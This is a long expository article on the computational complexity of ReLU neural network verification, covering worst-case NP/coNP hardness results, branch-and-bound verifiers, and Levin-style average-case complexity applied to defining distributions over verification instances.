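# Defining the instance distribution for average-case hardness of neural network verification

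## What neural network verification asks, and why its hardness depends on which instances are counted

Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether a neural network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot provide this guarantee. People want such guarantees for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, read traffic signs or screen files for malware. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all its instances in time polynomial in their size. Researchers often add that typical instances are easier or harder than this, without defining "typical". Whether such a claim is true depends on the probability distribution over instances.

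Verification checks properties narrower than "the network is correct". Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train a network to do it. But people can define properties such as robustness, the most-studied one, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network always picks the same class as the large one it replaces).

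### Networks, boxes and properties

A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and then usually applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each coordinate; the last layer often skips this step. Bollig takes the weights to be rational numbers so that every network has a finite description, since complexity theory measures running time against the length of that description.

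The set of allowed inputs is usually a box, which restricts each input coordinate to an interval. For example, the images whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most ε form a box. The property is a condition on the outputs, normally one or more linear inequalities. A verification instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property. It is safe if the property holds for every allowed input, and unsafe otherwise.

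Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

A = ReLU(2x₁), B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with output y = −A + B.

The property y > −0.5 fails at the input (0.3, 0.7), where A is 0.6 and B is ReLU(−0.4) = 0, so y = −0.6. The instance is therefore unsafe, which takes a few multiplications to confirm.

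If we keep the network and the box but change the property to y ≤ 0.4, we can't settle the instance with a single input. If x₁ ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and y = 0. If x₁ > 0, then A = 2x₁, while B is at most x₁ because x₂ is never negative, so y is at most −x₁, which is negative. These two cases cover every input, so the instance is safe.

### Why a violation has a short witness and safety may not

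NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. The question "Does a violation exist?" seems clearly to be in NP, with the violating input as the certificate. Guy Katz and colleagues made this argument in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex solver.

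In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed a gap in the argument. Inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits a violating input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess one bit for each ReLU neuron, indicating whether it is on (passing its input through) or off (outputting 0). Once those bits are fixed, the network reduces to a single linear function, and the search for a violation becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length, so every unsafe instance has a short violating input.

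A network with N ReLU neurons can have up to 2^N on/off patterns, and a proof of safety has to cover all of them. Some safe instances still have short proofs, such as the two-line argument above. But deciding whether an instance is safe is coNP-complete (Bollig; Sälzer and Lange), so if every safe instance had a short, checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

### The worst-case results

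The NP-hardness half of the theorem comes from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a formula of three-literal clauses. The construction gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if none is; a negated variable enters as 1 − x. The sum of these terms equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

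However, a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a component, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), whose output was supposed to stay between 0 and ε only for x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange observe that this condition fails for small ε, because the input x = 2ε produces an output of 0. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this half of the proof differently in a journal version of their paper.

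Verification remains hard under severe restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, so the shape of the input set does not cause the hardness.

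Verification is tractable for some restricted classes of networks. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a constant, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm that tries every pattern of on and off neurons. For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs d, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm polynomial in the number of neurons n. Each neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane, n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions, and the algorithm solves linear programs on each region. Because the exponent is d, the algorithm is little help with images, which have many inputs. Depth also matters, since according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether a violation exists is already NP-complete with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer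 if the number of layers can grow.

Verification remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough. For a given input, the critical radius is the largest perturbation size at which the network is still guaranteed to classify it correctly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of this radius. Here n is the number of neurons, and perturbation size is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates (the ℓ1 norm). The proof reduces from Set Cover, the problem of finding the fewest subsets from a list that together contain every element of a universe. The network has one input per subset, all initially 0, and its output turns positive only when the inputs close to 1 correspond to subsets that cover everything.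 The smallest perturbation that makes the output positive therefore has a size roughly equal to the number of subsets in the smallest cover, which is already known to be hard to approximate. Under the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3SAT needs exponential time, they also rule out algorithms with the same guarantee that run in time 2^(o(n^c)), for some constant c between 0 and 1.

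### What a user can take from them

These results imply that nobody should promise a verifier that is both correct and fast on every network. They concern infinite families of instances as size grows. They don't establish how hard one particular network is to verify, because for any single instance a trivial program prints the right answer.

Worst-case hardness proofs also don't give the proportion of hard instances. Their reductions produce networks that encode logic formulas, not networks obtained by training. Sälzer and Lange reply that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, and think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class that is solvable in polynomial time. That is a fair point about classes, but hard instances can be rare within a class, and a worst-case proof shows only that they exist.

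In experiments on small networks, Weng and colleagues' methods computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact values that Reluplex found, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. These results are compatible with their hardness theorem, which rules out a guarantee over all networks. They also don't ensure that the bounds will be as close on another network.

### Where a complete verifier spends its time

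A complete verifier, given enough time, always classifies an instance correctly as safe or unsafe. It first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input over the whole box. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, if u ≤ 0 it is always off, and in both cases it behaves linearly. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. For these, the verifier replaces the ReLU with linear bounds, the upper one being the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and derives a bound on the output in polynomial time. If that bound proves the property, the verifier stops. A certifier stops here either way, and returns "don't know" if the bound is too loose. In the hand example both neurons are unstable, with inputs in [−2, 2] for A and [−2, 1] for B. The linear bounds allow B to reach 2/3 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so they give y ≤ 2/3. The true maximum is 0, so y ≤ 0.4 holds, but the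 bound of 2/3 is too loose to prove it.

To close the gap, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and recomputes the bounds in each. This method, branch-and-bound, is used by leading tools such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes. Splitting on B first finishes the example in two cases: with B off, y = −A ≤ 0, and with B on, y is at most −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Splitting on A first takes three cases, because the linear bounds give only y ≤ 1/2 when A is on, so the verifier has to split on B as well. For the unsafe property, Swisa and Katz prefer to start with A, since A off forces y = 0 and removes half the search. Each case takes roughly one more round of bounding, so the running time depends mainly on the number of cases,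 which can reach 2^k with k unstable neurons. Practical tools therefore set a time limit and return an inconclusive answer when it expires, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

### One verifier, two averages

Most published evidence about ordinary instances consists of averages over some collection, such as the benchmarks of the annual competition VNN-COMP. Swisa and Katz compared ways of choosing the next split on two collections built from the same aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One contained 180 safety queries, covering four properties on each of 45 networks, and the other contained 3,000 robustness queries around 1,000 random inputs to a single network. Their learned method cut average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting. They counted runs that hit the one-hour limit as taking one hour, so averages that include timeouts understate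 the true running time.

A simple example shows how much average hardness can depend on the choice of instances. A network has 20 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. Neuron i computes ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5), and the network outputs the sum of these values. The property is that the output is at most 12. Each input box extends 0.05 from its centre in every coordinate, so neuron i is unstable exactly when the centre's i-th coordinate lies within 0.05 of 0.5. A crude verifier solves one linear program for every on/off combination of the k unstable neurons, without pruning, for a total of 2^k.

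If each centre coordinate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each neuron is unstable with probability 0.1. An unstable neuron doubles the number of linear programs and a stable one leaves it unchanged, so each neuron multiplies the average number by 1.1. With 20 neurons, the average over instances is 1.1^20, or about 6.7. If the coordinates are drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the probability is 0.5 and the average is 1.5^20, or about 3,325.

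| How the centre points arise | Median linear programs | Average linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1,024 | 3,325 |
| 99% from the wide range, 1% from the narrow | 4 | 40 |

The network, the property, the box size and the verifier are the same in every row, and every instance is safe. A verifier with pruning would settle this network without splitting, because the upper bounds on the neurons add up to at most 11, but the arithmetic here assumes only that the work doubles with each unstable neuron. In the last row, one instance in a hundred comes from the narrow range, which multiplies the average by six and leaves the median unchanged. This makes it hard to call the instances "typically easy". Defining "typical" therefore requires both a distribution and a rule for how much the rare hard instances count, and Leonid Levin's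 theory of average-case complexity provides a formal version of both.

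## How complexity theory attaches a probability distribution to a problem

In worst-case complexity, a problem is a language, meaning the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes". Average-case complexity instead studies distributional problems, which are pairs (L, D) where L is a language and D is a family of probability distributions, one Dₙ for each input size n. For verification, L could be the set of unsafe instances, and Dₙ could be a procedure that draws an instance of size n, consisting of a network, an input box and a property.

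Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986) laid out the theory of average-case complexity using a single distribution on inputs of all lengths. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) uses a separate distribution for each input size, which is also common in cryptography.

Average-case theory needs a family of distributions, one for each input size, because "polynomial time" describes how running time grows with size. The 20-neuron example above has a distribution at only one size. It extends to N neurons if the property to verify is that the output is at most 0.6N and each centre coordinate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the box still extends 0.05 from its centre, the crude verifier solves 1.1^N linear programs on average, about 190 million at N = 200. If the box extends 1/N instead, the probability for each neuron is 2/N and the average is (1 + 2/N)^N,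 which never exceeds e², about 7.4. Both families give the same average of 6.7 at N = 20, so no experiment at that size can distinguish them.

### Why a polynomial mean is the wrong test

Polynomial expected running time is a poor definition of efficiency on average, because squaring an algorithm's running time on every input can make a polynomial mean exponential. Suppose machine A runs for n² steps on every input of length n, except on a fraction 2^(−n) of inputs, where it runs for 2^n steps. The rare inputs add 2^(−n) · 2^n = 1 to the mean, so the mean is at most n² + 1. If machine B takes the square of A's time on every input, as can happen when B simulates A on a different model of computer, the rare inputs add 2^(−n) · 2^(2n) = 2^n, and B's mean is exponential.

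The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so a definition of average polynomial time that accepts one algorithm should also accept another whose running time is the square of the first's. Levin's condition does this by raising the running time to a small enough constant power before averaging it. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, an algorithm with running time t(x) runs in average polynomial time if, for some constant c > 0, the expectation of t(x)^c over x drawn from Dₙ is O(n).

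With c = 1/4, machine A's ordinary inputs contribute at most (n²)^(1/4) = √n, and its rare inputs contribute at most 2^(−n) · 2^(n/4), which vanishes as n grows. Machine B's ordinary inputs contribute at most (n⁴)^(1/4) = n, and its rare inputs contribute at most 2^(−n) · 2^(n/2), which also vanishes, so both machines pass.

| At n = 50 | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on ordinary inputs | 2,500 | 6,250,000 |
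| Steps on a fraction 2^(−50) of inputs | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Mean number of steps | 2,501 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mean of (number of steps)^(1/4) | 7.1 | 50 |

The same trick works for any power. If t satisfies the condition with exponent c, then t^k satisfies it with exponent c/k.

A polynomial median running time also stays polynomial when the running time is squared, but the median ignores how slow the slowest inputs are. An algorithm that takes n² steps on two thirds of inputs and 2^n on the rest has a polynomial median, and few people would call it efficient. It fails Levin's condition, because the expectation of t^c is at least 2^(cn)/3, which is exponential for every c > 0. An algorithm can fail even when the fraction of slow inputs shrinks to zero. If it takes 2^n steps on a fraction 1/n of inputs and is fast on the rest, the expectation of t^c is still at least 2^(cn)/n. *Average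 Case Completeness* (1991) describes such algorithms, which almost always run in polynomial time but are still slow in Levin's sense.

Levin's condition is equivalent to a bound on the probability of slow inputs. By Markov's inequality, if the expectation of t^c is O(n), then the probability that t(x) is at least T is at most O(n)/T^c. Conversely, a bound of the form (polynomial in n)/T^c implies Levin's condition with a smaller exponent. For a verifier with a time limit, multiplying the limit by 2^(1/c), or 16 when c = 1/4, halves the bound on the fraction of instances it fails to finish.

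The crude verifier fails this test when the box has a fixed width, because the expectation of (2^k)^c is (1 + 0.1(2^c − 1))^N, which grows exponentially for every c > 0. It passes when the box extends 1/N. But both results describe one algorithm, and a distributional problem is hard only if every algorithm is slow on it. Here, as before, adding up the neurons' upper bounds immediately proves every instance safe. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) criticised average running-time analyses because they measure particular algorithms, not the difficulty of the problem. He added that the distributions arising in practice are hard to characterise, so an analysis on a "nice" distribution may not carry over to them.

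### Heuristics that never err

In practice, people stop an average-polynomial algorithm that runs too long and record "don't know". Complexity theorists formalize this as an errorless heuristic scheme, which takes an instance and a failure rate δ and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. It always outputs either the correct answer or "don't know", and it outputs "don't know" with probability at most δ over Dₙ.

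Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a distributional problem has an errorless heuristic scheme exactly when it has an average-polynomial algorithm. If the probability that the algorithm needs at least T steps is at most p(n)/T^c, then stopping it after (p(n)/δ)^(1/c) steps gives a scheme with failure probability at most δ. Conversely, running a scheme with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer yields an average-polynomial algorithm. The class of these problems is called AvgP.

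A complete verifier with a time limit is an errorless heuristic if its timeouts become rare quickly enough as the limit grows. A certifier is also never wrong, but it returns "don't know" on every unsafe instance. Unless it is combined with a search for violations, it can therefore be an errorless heuristic only under a distribution where unsafe instances are rare.

A heuristic that may err always answers in polynomial time, but its answer may be wrong on a small fraction of instances. This is a much weaker guarantee than never being wrong. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 11* (2023) illustrates the difference with cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. If a fair coin toss decides whether to include each possible edge in a graph on n vertices, the largest clique usually has about 2 log₂ n vertices. So for any k above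 2.01 log₂ n, a program that prints "no clique of size k" without reading the graph is almost always right.

One way to certify that answer is to write the graph as a matrix with 1 for an edge, −1 for a missing edge and 1 on the diagonal. A clique of size k forces the matrix's spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) to be at least k, whereas the norm for a random graph is almost always at most 10√n. An algorithm can therefore compute the norm and answer "no clique" if it is below k, and "don't know" otherwise. This algorithm is never wrong, and it usually answers "no clique" on a random graph when k exceeds 10√n. For k between roughly 2 log₂ n and √n, the lecture notes give no efficient errorless heuristic, although the program that ignores its input still succeeds in that range.

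If 99% of the verification instances in a distribution are safe, a program that always prints "safe" errs on only 1% of them, but those are all the unsafe instances. A sound verifier must never call an unsafe instance safe, so only errorless heuristics model sound verification. A claim that verification is "easy on average" is therefore useful to someone who wants a guarantee only if it refers to errorless heuristics.

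Replacing "don't know" with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless heuristic into one that may err, so any problem that is easy in the errorless sense is also easy when errors are allowed. In 1995 Impagliazzo did not know whether all NP problems are easy in the errorless sense if they are all easy when errors are allowed.

### Which distributions the theory allows

If the theory allowed every distribution, average-case complexity would be equivalent to worst-case complexity. Levin proved this, and Li and Vitányi later gave a proof based on Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. Their proof gives each string x of length n a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). If a polynomial-time algorithm for a decidable language errs with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution, it can err at only finitely many lengths. The alphabetically first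 string of length n on which it errs can be described in little more than log₂ n bits, as "the first error at length n", so its probability is close to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For large n that exceeds 1/n³, so no such string can exist. A lookup table can correct the errors at the remaining lengths, so any language that is easy on average under this distribution is also easy in the worst case.

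To stay distinct from worst-case complexity, average-case complexity considers only distributions that someone could plausibly generate. A family is samplable if a randomized algorithm, given n, outputs a draw from Dₙ in time polynomial in n. Bogdanov and Trevisan justify this by treating the sampler as an adversary that has the same computing power as the solver and looks for hard instances. A program that trains a network from a random seed and attaches a box and a property is a sampler in this sense if training takes polynomial time. A program that builds each instance around a hidden violation is also a sampler, and it produces a planted distribution. Smoothed complexity, in which an adversary chooses an instance and random noise perturbs it, does not meet this definition because the adversary need not be an efficient algorithm.

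Impagliazzo's example from chip design shows how samplable distributions may leave out the instances that matter. Checking that a circuit computes a specified function is a coNP problem, much like checking that a network is safe. An algorithm might succeed on most circuits, but a designer cares about the smallest circuits that meet the specification. Finding those circuits seems to take exponential time, so they may not come from any samplable distribution, and the algorithm could fail on them.

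Levin's 1986 paper used a narrower class. A family is computable if a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate, for any string x, the total probability of all strings up to and including x in alphabetical order. The uniform distribution on n-bit strings is computable. Every computable family is samplable, since a sampler can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string at which the running total passes that number. The converse holds only if P = P^#P, which would mean a polynomial-time algorithm could count the satisfying assignments of any formula. A standard candidate for a samplable family that isn't computable is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that efficient algorithms can't distinguish from random.

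### Reductions that respect probability

In worst-case complexity, a reduction from L to L′ is a polynomial-time function f such that x is in L exactly when f(x) is in L′. This isn't enough for average-case complexity, because f might map typical inputs of L to inputs of L′ that almost never occur, and a solver that does well on average can fail on those inputs.

Levin's remedy is to add a second requirement, called domination. There must be a polynomial p such that, for every output y, the probability that f maps a random input from Dₙ to y is at most p(n) times the probability of y under D′. If a heuristic for L′ fails on a set of instances with probability δ/p(n) under D′, then f maps a random input from Dₙ into that set with probability at most δ. Applying f and then running the heuristic therefore solves L with probability at least 1 − δ on inputs drawn from Dₙ.

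The reduction from 3SAT described earlier shows how domination can fail. Each clause's hidden neuron has input weight −1 or +1 for the clause's three variables and 0 for the rest. In a formula with 100 variables and independently drawn clauses, each particular clause has probability about 2^(−20), because there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. In a random network whose weights are −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, the chance that one neuron's 100 input weights match a given clause is 3^(−100), or about 2^(−158). The formula is therefore about 2^138 times as likely, per clause, as the network that encodes it, and no polynomial can bound this ratio as the size grows. Even if random 3SAT is hard, this reduction doesn't show that verifying such random networks is hard, though another reduction might.

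Domination is easy to satisfy if we may choose D′ to fit. We can draw a formula, apply the reduction, and let D′ be the distribution of the resulting networks. Domination then holds with p = 1. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so if some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, then so is verification under some samplable distribution. But that distribution consists of networks that encode the other problem, and Bogdanov and Trevisan would call such instances very unnatural.

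A problem is complete for distributional NP if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in this way. Levin proved that a tiling problem is complete. Its input is a set of legal square tiles, each with a letter at every corner, and a random row of matching tiles. The problem is to decide whether legal tiles can extend the row to a full square. If this problem has an average-polynomial algorithm, so does every NP problem with a computable distribution.

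Bogdanov and Trevisan prove the same for bounded halting, which asks whether a nondeterministic machine M accepts an input x within t steps. The usual reduction to bounded halting leaves x unchanged, so if the distribution of x is skewed, the distribution of the new instances is skewed too. Their reduction first compresses x. Because the distribution is computable, an efficient code can give x a codeword of at most 1 + log₂(1/Dₙ(x)) bits, so likely inputs get short codewords. If the codeword for x has length ℓ, a uniformly random string of length ℓ equals it with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is at least Dₙ(x)/2, and domination follows. The machine in the new instance decodes the codeword to recover x, then runs the original computation.

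### From uniform to samplable distributions

The compression argument breaks down for samplable distributions, because nobody knows how to compute the probability of a given output from the sampler alone. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin proved a theorem that avoids this problem. As Bogdanov and Trevisan state it, if every problem in NP is easy on average under the uniform distribution, then the same is true under every samplable distribution. "Easy" here allows randomized algorithms, and the theorem holds both for heuristics that may err and for errorless ones, which never err whatever their coin tosses.

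One proof works by inverting the sampler S, which turns random bits r into an instance S(r). The question "Is S(r) in L?" is an NP problem on uniformly distributed bits r, so by hypothesis it has a good algorithm. To use that algorithm on a given instance x, we have to find bits r with S(r) = x. If all NP problems are easy under the uniform distribution, then there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs. An algorithm can therefore recover suitable bits r for most x and then solve the new problem on them.

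The theorem is about NP as a whole. Its proof uses algorithms for two other problems, inverting S and deciding whether S(r) is in L, and never uses an algorithm for L itself under the uniform distribution. So the theorem does not imply that verification is easy for trained networks if it is easy for uniformly random ones. The difficulty of a single problem can depend on the distribution. For example, 3SAT is easy on random formulas with so many clauses that contradictions are obvious, but if some NP problem is hard on average, then 3SAT is hard under some other samplable distribution.

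Ben-David and colleagues proved that if every NP decision problem is easy under the uniform distribution, then randomized algorithms can also find solutions under that distribution. For verification, that would mean finding a violating input, but the hypothesis again covers all of NP, not just verification.

### Why NP-hardness does not give average-case hardness

NP-complete problems can be easy on random instances. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete, but in the coin-toss graphs above a greedy algorithm almost always finds a clique of size 0.99 log₂ n. It picks a vertex, keeps only its neighbours and repeats. Each step roughly halves the graph, so the algorithm runs for about log₂ n steps.

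The average-case hardness of random 3SAT depends on the number of clauses, m. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula on n variables has 2^n · (7/8)^m satisfying assignments in expectation. Above m = 6n this tends to zero and almost every formula is unsatisfiable. Near m = n³ a formula is likely to contain all eight sign patterns on some three variables, which is an easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. According to the lecture notes, the best efficient errorless heuristics need m to be about n^1.5, and none is known for m between 6n and a little below n^1.5. The worst-case theorem for 3SAT is the same in all these ranges.

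P ≠ NP is not known to imply that some NP problem is hard on average. Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to the possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist there, but finding them is intractable. The natural way to rule out Heuristica would be a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, an efficient procedure that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem using any solver that works on most instances of some distributional NP problem.

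Bogdanov and Trevisan proved a theorem implying that such reductions probably don't exist if they are non-adaptive, meaning that all queries to the solver are fixed before any answers are seen. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) gives the formal version: if a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-hard language to an NP problem under the uniform distribution tolerates solvers that fail on a 1/n^c fraction of inputs, then coNP ⊆ NP/poly. NP/poly is NP with an extra advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input size. The inclusion would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, to its third level, and most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The theorem extends to any samplable distribution.

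The argument builds on an earlier one by Feigenbaum and Fortnow for reductions in which each question is uniformly distributed whatever the input. A checker runs the reduction m times with fresh random bits and sends all the questions to an untrusted prover, which must attach a certificate to every "yes". The prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the true answer is "yes". The checker's advice string contains the fraction of "yes" instances at that length, so the checker can estimate how many to expect. To change the reduction's verdict, the prover must lie at least once in each of the m runs. If each run asks k questions, at least m/k of those lies fall on questions in the same position, and for large enough m the shortfall of "yes" answers exceeds any plausible random fluctuation. The checker can confirm both membership and non-membership this way, so the original language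 is in both NP/poly and coNP/poly.

Bogdanov and Trevisan removed the assumption that the reduction's queries have a fixed distribution. Their checker hides each query among many random ones, so the prover doesn't know where a lie would help. If the reduction makes some query far more often than it occurs under the problem's distribution, the checker treats the answer as "don't know". Such queries are rare under the problem's distribution, and the reduction has to work even with a solver that fails on them.

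The theorem doesn't cover adaptive reductions, reductions that inspect the solver's program rather than only querying it, or reductions that work only when the solver is efficient. It also doesn't show that NP is easy on average. But it means we shouldn't expect a standard non-adaptive reduction to derive the hardness of verifying random networks from the NP-hardness of verification. A proof would have to start from an average-case assumption, such as the hardness of certifying that random 3SAT formulas are unsatisfiable, or use a kind of reduction the theorem doesn't cover.

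### Random self-reducibility, and what has been shown since

Some problems are about as hard on average as in the worst case. The standard example is the discrete logarithm, where we are given a generator g of a finite cyclic group of order q and an element h, and must find the exponent y with g^y = h. Suppose an algorithm solves this for 1% of elements. To solve it for an arbitrary h, we can pick a random exponent r between 0 and q − 1 and run the algorithm on h · g^r. This element is uniformly random, so the algorithm succeeds with probability 1%. When it does, subtracting r from its answer modulo q gives y. Each answer is easy to check, and 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. A problem is called random self-reducible if any instance can be turned into random instances whose answers give the answer to the original.

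For example, the powers of 2 modulo 11 run through all ten nonzero remainders. To find the logarithm of 9 with r = 7, we multiply 9 by 2⁷, which is 7 modulo 11. This gives 9 × 7 = 63, or 8 modulo 11, and the logarithm of 8 is 3. Subtracting 7 from 3 gives −4, or 6 modulo 10, so the logarithm of 9 is 6. As a check, 2⁶ = 64, which leaves remainder 9.

A random self-reduction for verification would have to turn an arbitrary network into a random one and still recover the original answer. Reordering the hidden neurons preserves the answer, as does multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number, but these changes only rewrite the same function. The obstacle is probably fundamental, since Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem, restated in *On Basing One-way Permutations on NP-hard Problems under Quantum Reductions* (2018), rules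 out non-adaptive random self-reductions for NP-complete problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

Neither the discrete logarithm nor any other problem with a known link between worst-case and average-case hardness is thought to be NP-complete. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a certain distributional NP problem is at least as hard on average as approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is in the worst case. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors. The approximation problems that his method and its successors start from lie in both NP and coNP, so they are unlikely to be NP-hard.

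Shuichi Hirahara found a link between worst-case and average-case hardness that may extend further, in work dated to 2017 by University of Ottawa notes. His problem asks whether a short program can print a given string within a given number of steps. The algorithm only has to distinguish strings that some program of size s prints within the time limit from strings that no program of size s + Δ prints, even with unlimited time. The gap Δ is about √s, up to logarithmic factors. Hirahara proved that if this problem has a polynomial-time errorless heuristic, then a randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves it on every input. There is evidence that the problem lies outside coNP, because otherwise short certificates would exist for the unsatisfiability of random 3SAT formulas with fewer clauses than current methods can handle.

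His proof uses the heuristic to compress strings, which requires the heuristic to be a short, efficient program. The proof avoids the barrier because an arbitrary solver wouldn't have that property. If someone showed that Hirahara's problem is NP-complete, then the randomized-algorithm version of P ≠ NP would imply that some distributional NP problem has no efficient errorless heuristic, and Heuristica would be excluded for errorless algorithms. Hirahara has proved NP-completeness for related problems. In 2023 Rahul Ilango gave evidence that another related problem, finding the smallest circuit for a function, is NP-complete, but his argument depends on an unproven average-case assumption.

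## What must be specified to define a distribution over verification instances

Anyone making a claim about typical verification instances must specify the whole procedure for drawing them, including what looks like experimental detail, such as the number of training steps, the digits kept in each weight, or the radius of the box (the most that any input coordinate may change). These details can determine whether verification is easy on average. The table specifies them for one made-up robustness problem with d inputs.

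| Choice | One way to fix it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and its growth | d inputs, one hidden layer of d ReLU neurons, two outputs |
| Data and sample size | d² points uniform in [0, 1]^d, labelled by whether their coordinates sum to more than d/2 |
| Optimizer, seed, stopping rule | Gradient descent from Gaussian weights, a fresh random seed per network, 100 passes over the data |
| Weight precision | 16 binary digits after the point, exact arithmetic |
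| Centre of the box | A new point from the data distribution |
| Radius | 1/d in every coordinate |
| Property | Every point in the box gets the same class as the centre |
| Filtering | None |

The recipe works for d = 10 and for d = 10,000, so it defines a family of distributions and not just one.

### Choices that determine the network

The rule for how networks grow matters as much as the architecture. With a fixed number of inputs, the region-counting algorithm described earlier runs in polynomial time as a single hidden layer gets wider, but verification is hard even with one input if the network keeps getting deeper.

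We also need a measure of instance size. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, counts the neurons plus the nonzero weights and biases, and separately records the length of the longest number in binary. Neuron and parameter counts can differ a lot. For example, a fully connected network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 200 ReLU neurons but 89,610 weights and biases. If each count is at most a polynomial in the other, Levin's condition holds for both or for neither, because it allows any constant power of the running time.

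The data source influences the weights through training, so it has to be something a program can sample from, such as a formula, a simulator or a list of images. The definition must also specify how the number of training examples grows with d, because a program can train on d² examples in polynomial time but can't read 2^d examples in that time.

Networks with the same architecture and training data can take very different amounts of time to verify, depending on how they were trained. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits with two adversarially trained versions, whose training included deliberately perturbed inputs. Their verifier timed out on 69 times as many queries for one adversarially trained version as for the ordinary classifier, and 59 times as many for the other.

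Whether the random seed is fixed or redrawn determines what the probability is taken over. If every experiment uses the same seed, the training procedure produces one network, and an average over test images describes only that network. A distribution over networks requires a fresh seed for each draw. The stopping rule also needs a limit on training length, because "train until the loss falls below 0.01" may run forever.

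Weight precision matters because a Gaussian random number has infinitely many digits, and an instance must be a finite string. Soltanalian rounds each coefficient to a multiple of 2^(−B) and clips it to the range from −2 to 2, which leaves 2^(B+2) + 1 possible values, or about 4.2 million at B = 20. The probability of each value is a difference between two values of the normal distribution function, so a program can tabulate these probabilities approximately and draw from the table. In this construction B grows logarithmically with network size, so the table has polynomial length.

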